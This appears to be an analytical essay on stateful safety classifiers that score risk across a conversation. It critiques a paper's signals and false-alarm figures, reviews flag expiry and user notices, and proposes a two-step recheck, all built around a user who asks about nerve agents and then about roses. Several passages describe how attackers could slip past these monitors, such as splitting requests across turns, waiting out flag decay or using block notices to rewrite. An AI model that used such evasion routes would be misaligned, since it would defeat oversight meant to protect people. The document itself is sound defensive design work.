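The disclosure signal rises as the assistant reveals more about a person or organisation, and it rises faster as the details approach a complete profile. Each public detail adds 0.05 to the sensitivity total for that person or organisation, and each restricted detail adds 0.35, before the system scales the total.

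The paper recommends giving old details less weight over time in long conversations, but doesn't test this. In its experiments, a conversation's score is the highest score that any turn reached, so later harmless turns can't lower it.

The formula gives an odd result for the rose grower. Suppose drift is 0.45 when the user moves from nerve agents to roses, and 0.05 when the user asks about nerve agents again. Disclosure is zero in both cases. If the system calculates the refusal trend from just these two turns, with the paper's adjustable scaling constant set to 1, the signal is 0.73 when an answer follows the refusal and 0.50 when a second refusal does. The totals are

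roses: 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.73 ≈ 0.30

nerve agents again: 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ 0.12

So the person who moves on to gardening gets a higher risk score than the person who keeps asking for a nerve agent. Neither score reaches the suggested warning level of 0.45, and the message filter should still catch the repeated request. But the signals designed to detect manipulation also respond to an innocent change of subject.

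An experiment in the same paper supports this concern. It compared attacks with ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, using three user messages in each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the weighted sum scored 0.083, which means it usually rated the ordinary chats as riskier than the attacks. The researchers think this happened because drift responds to variety in the subjects, not to harm.

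They recommend a small neural network instead, which uses the three signals along with others such as the length of the reply and the message filter's score. In training, every turn gets the label of the whole conversation, and later turns count for more, so the last of eight turns has eight times the weight of the first. In one type of attack added to the training data, a harmful request sits between long harmless messages, so the harmless messages after it are also labelled "unsafe". This teaches the network to flag harmless messages like the rose grower's because of an earlier request.

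To stop the network from relying on the surface style of the examples, the researchers trained a second version with an extra penalty whenever the type of attack could be identified from its internal state. When they reworded the test conversations, this version's score stayed at 0.919, while the basic version's fell from 0.993 to 0.829.

They then ran both versions on about 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats with no known unsafe keywords. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about the false alarms.

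| Version of the network | Test set used to choose the threshold | False alarms in the text | False alarms in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Original | 11.6% | 0% |
| Basic | Reworded | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Trained to ignore attack type | Original | 0% | 60.0% |
| Trained to ignore attack type | Reworded | 0% | 0% |

The 60.0% is probably not a typing error, because a note attributes it to many ordinary chats scoring close to the threshold. Only the figures for the reworded set are consistent, and they favour the second version.

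The weighted sum also produced no false alarms at either of its newer thresholds, but the researchers attribute this to a saturated signal. In long ordinary chats, names of people and places had raised the disclosure signal so high that it no longer distinguished between conversations, and the total stayed below a high threshold. The lack of false alarms is therefore not evidence that the method recognises harmless chats. The table also lists the same thresholds for the weighted sum and the basic network, although each method was supposed to have its own.

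After the researchers added two more types of attack, thresholds chosen to catch 90% of attacks falsely flagged 80% of ordinary chats with the basic version and 100% with the second. Choosing the second version's threshold from the ordinary chats instead reduced its false alarms to zero, but raised the threshold only from 0.476 to 0.492. All the ordinary chats scored within that narrow range, so a small change in how people write could bring the false alarms back.

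The paper also reports that attack detection rose from 90% to 100% when the threshold went up. That is impossible for the same model on the same conversations, because raising the threshold can't increase detection. The 90% may have been a target rather than a measured rate.

A threshold chosen from artificial conversations caught only 20.7% of attacks written by people and falsely flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats. The basic network still ranked most attacks above ordinary chats, with a ranking score of 0.919, so the threshold was the main problem. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that read the full conversation, scored 0.997. The network's advantages are that it is fast and that developers can see which signals contributed to a flag.

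### Deleting or expiring old flags

Deleting a refused question from the stored conversation can prevent repeated flags, but it can also hide misuse. Someone might ask for a complete plan for a burglary, get a refusal, and then ask for the parts one at a time. Without the first question, the parts may look harmless. A company could keep the refused question out of the assistant's context but still show it to the system that scores the conversation's direction. That would work only if a high direction score alone couldn't block a harmless request.

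The effect of a stored flag needs to fade over time instead. Suppose the flag starts with the earlier multiplier of 20, and the amount above 1 halves every day. The risk for the borderline message then falls from 38% to 24% after a day and about 3% after a week. However, an attacker can avoid most of the flag's effect by waiting a week.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a record limited by both time and relevance. ChatGPT can use short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others when they are relevant to a serious safety concern in a later chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited period, but doesn't say how long. The relevance condition is more useful to the rose grower than the time limit, because it should protect an unrelated question even before the notes expire.

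In OpenAI's internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the size of these gains is unclear. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes, but OpenAI doesn't report how often a note made ChatGPT treat a harmless request as dangerous. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors that could affect later chats. The system guides the assistant's replies and isn't a blocking classifier.

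How long an earlier request should affect the judgement of later ones depends on the danger. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, declined the chatbot's suggestions of outside help, and then asked to talk about medieval history. In 53.6% of the conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help again after the change of subject. The rate for individual chatbots ranged from 1.3% to 99.3%.

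The odds of a new recommendation were about ten times higher when the user had expressed an intention to act than a passive wish to be dead. That seems reasonable, since the user may still be in danger while discussing castles. The question about castles is still harmless, so an assistant can answer it and also mention a crisis line. These were assistants' replies, not classifier blocks, but they show that a system can take an earlier risk into account without refusing the next request.

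### Telling the user what caused the block

If the system told the rose grower that the nerve-agent question had caused the block, they could delete the question or open a new chat. *Stateful Guardrails* proposes a "decision certificate" for this purpose. The certificate identifies the signals that contributed most to the decision and summarises the relevant parts of the conversation, but leaves out the thresholds and the exact definitions of the signals.

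An attacker can also use such a notice to learn which part of a split-up project to rewrite. In the rose grower's case, the notice reveals very little, because the system has already openly refused the nerve-agent question. A company could therefore name an earlier message if the system had already refused it, and give a more general explanation otherwise.

The paper also suggests responding in stages. The system would first warn the user and ask what they want, then add checks, then switch to a more cautious model, and end the conversation only if the risk continued. If the system flagged the rose grower by mistake, they would have to explain their request briefly but could still get an answer. The paper doesn't test the certificate or the stages.

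### A two-step check

A system could also recheck a request before blocking it. The classifier first reads the whole conversation. If it flags the latest request, another model identifies the earlier exchanges that have nothing to do with it. The software removes those exchanges, and the classifier scores the request again:

block only if g(h, x) ≥ τ and g(h′, x) ≥ τ

Here h′ is the history without the unrelated exchanges. The invented scores below show how the check would work with a threshold of 0.5.

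| Conversation | Score with full history | Score after the removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents, then pruning roses | 0.62 | 0.02 | Allowed |
| A sedative in someone's drink, then "How long does it take to work?" | 0.90 | 0.90 | Blocked |
| Questions about an ex-partner's office and working hours, then "Which streets near there have no cameras?" | 0.75 | 0.75 | Blocked |
| The same questions, then "Which streets near the station have no cameras?" | 0.70 | 0.10 | Allowed by mistake |

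In the rose grower's chat, the software removes the nerve-agent question and the refusal, and the new score is low enough to allow the request. If the grower had also described their soil and climate, the software would keep those messages because they are related to pruning, which is an improvement on clearing the whole chat.

In the third example, the word "there" clearly refers to the earlier questions, so the model keeps them and the system blocks the request. In the last example, the question makes sense by itself. If the model looks only for shared words or subjects, it may remove the questions about the ex-partner and leave a question that a photographer or privacy campaigner might ask. The model should therefore look for a shared purpose, which is much harder to identify and which the user may be trying to hide.

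The assistant should receive the same shortened history as the classifier. Otherwise an attacker could refer to an old request that is in the assistant's history but not the classifier's. Users could still combine several harmless-looking answers themselves.

Suppose a system handles a million harmless requests and wrongly blocks 200 of them because of an earlier flag, as in the example in the section on testing. If the recheck releases 90% of these, only 20 remain blocked. Suppose the system also catches 80 of 100 attacks spread over several turns, but the recheck mistakenly releases 5% of those 80, leaving 76 caught. A company might accept four more missed attacks to unblock 180 harmless requests if the attacks produced spam, but not if they could help someone build a weapon, so it could use the recheck for only some kinds of harm.

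Some harmful requests might also pass because guard models' verdicts can change with the surrounding text. The company could require a score well below the threshold, such as 0.2, before overturning a block. The rose question would still pass easily.

The recheck wouldn't take much extra compute, since it applies only to flagged requests. Anthropic already sends traffic flagged by a probe to a second classifier, and that step could be a convenient place for the recheck. If the recheck used a probe, though, the assistant would have to process the shortened conversation again to produce new activations.

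The two-step check addresses both a repeated flag on an old message and a distorted judgement of the new one. If the user's account also has a stored flag, the recheck would have to use the ordinary threshold. Otherwise, the old flag could still get the rose question blocked. The recheck can only release requests, so it can't catch misuse the first step missed, such as a project spread across several chats.
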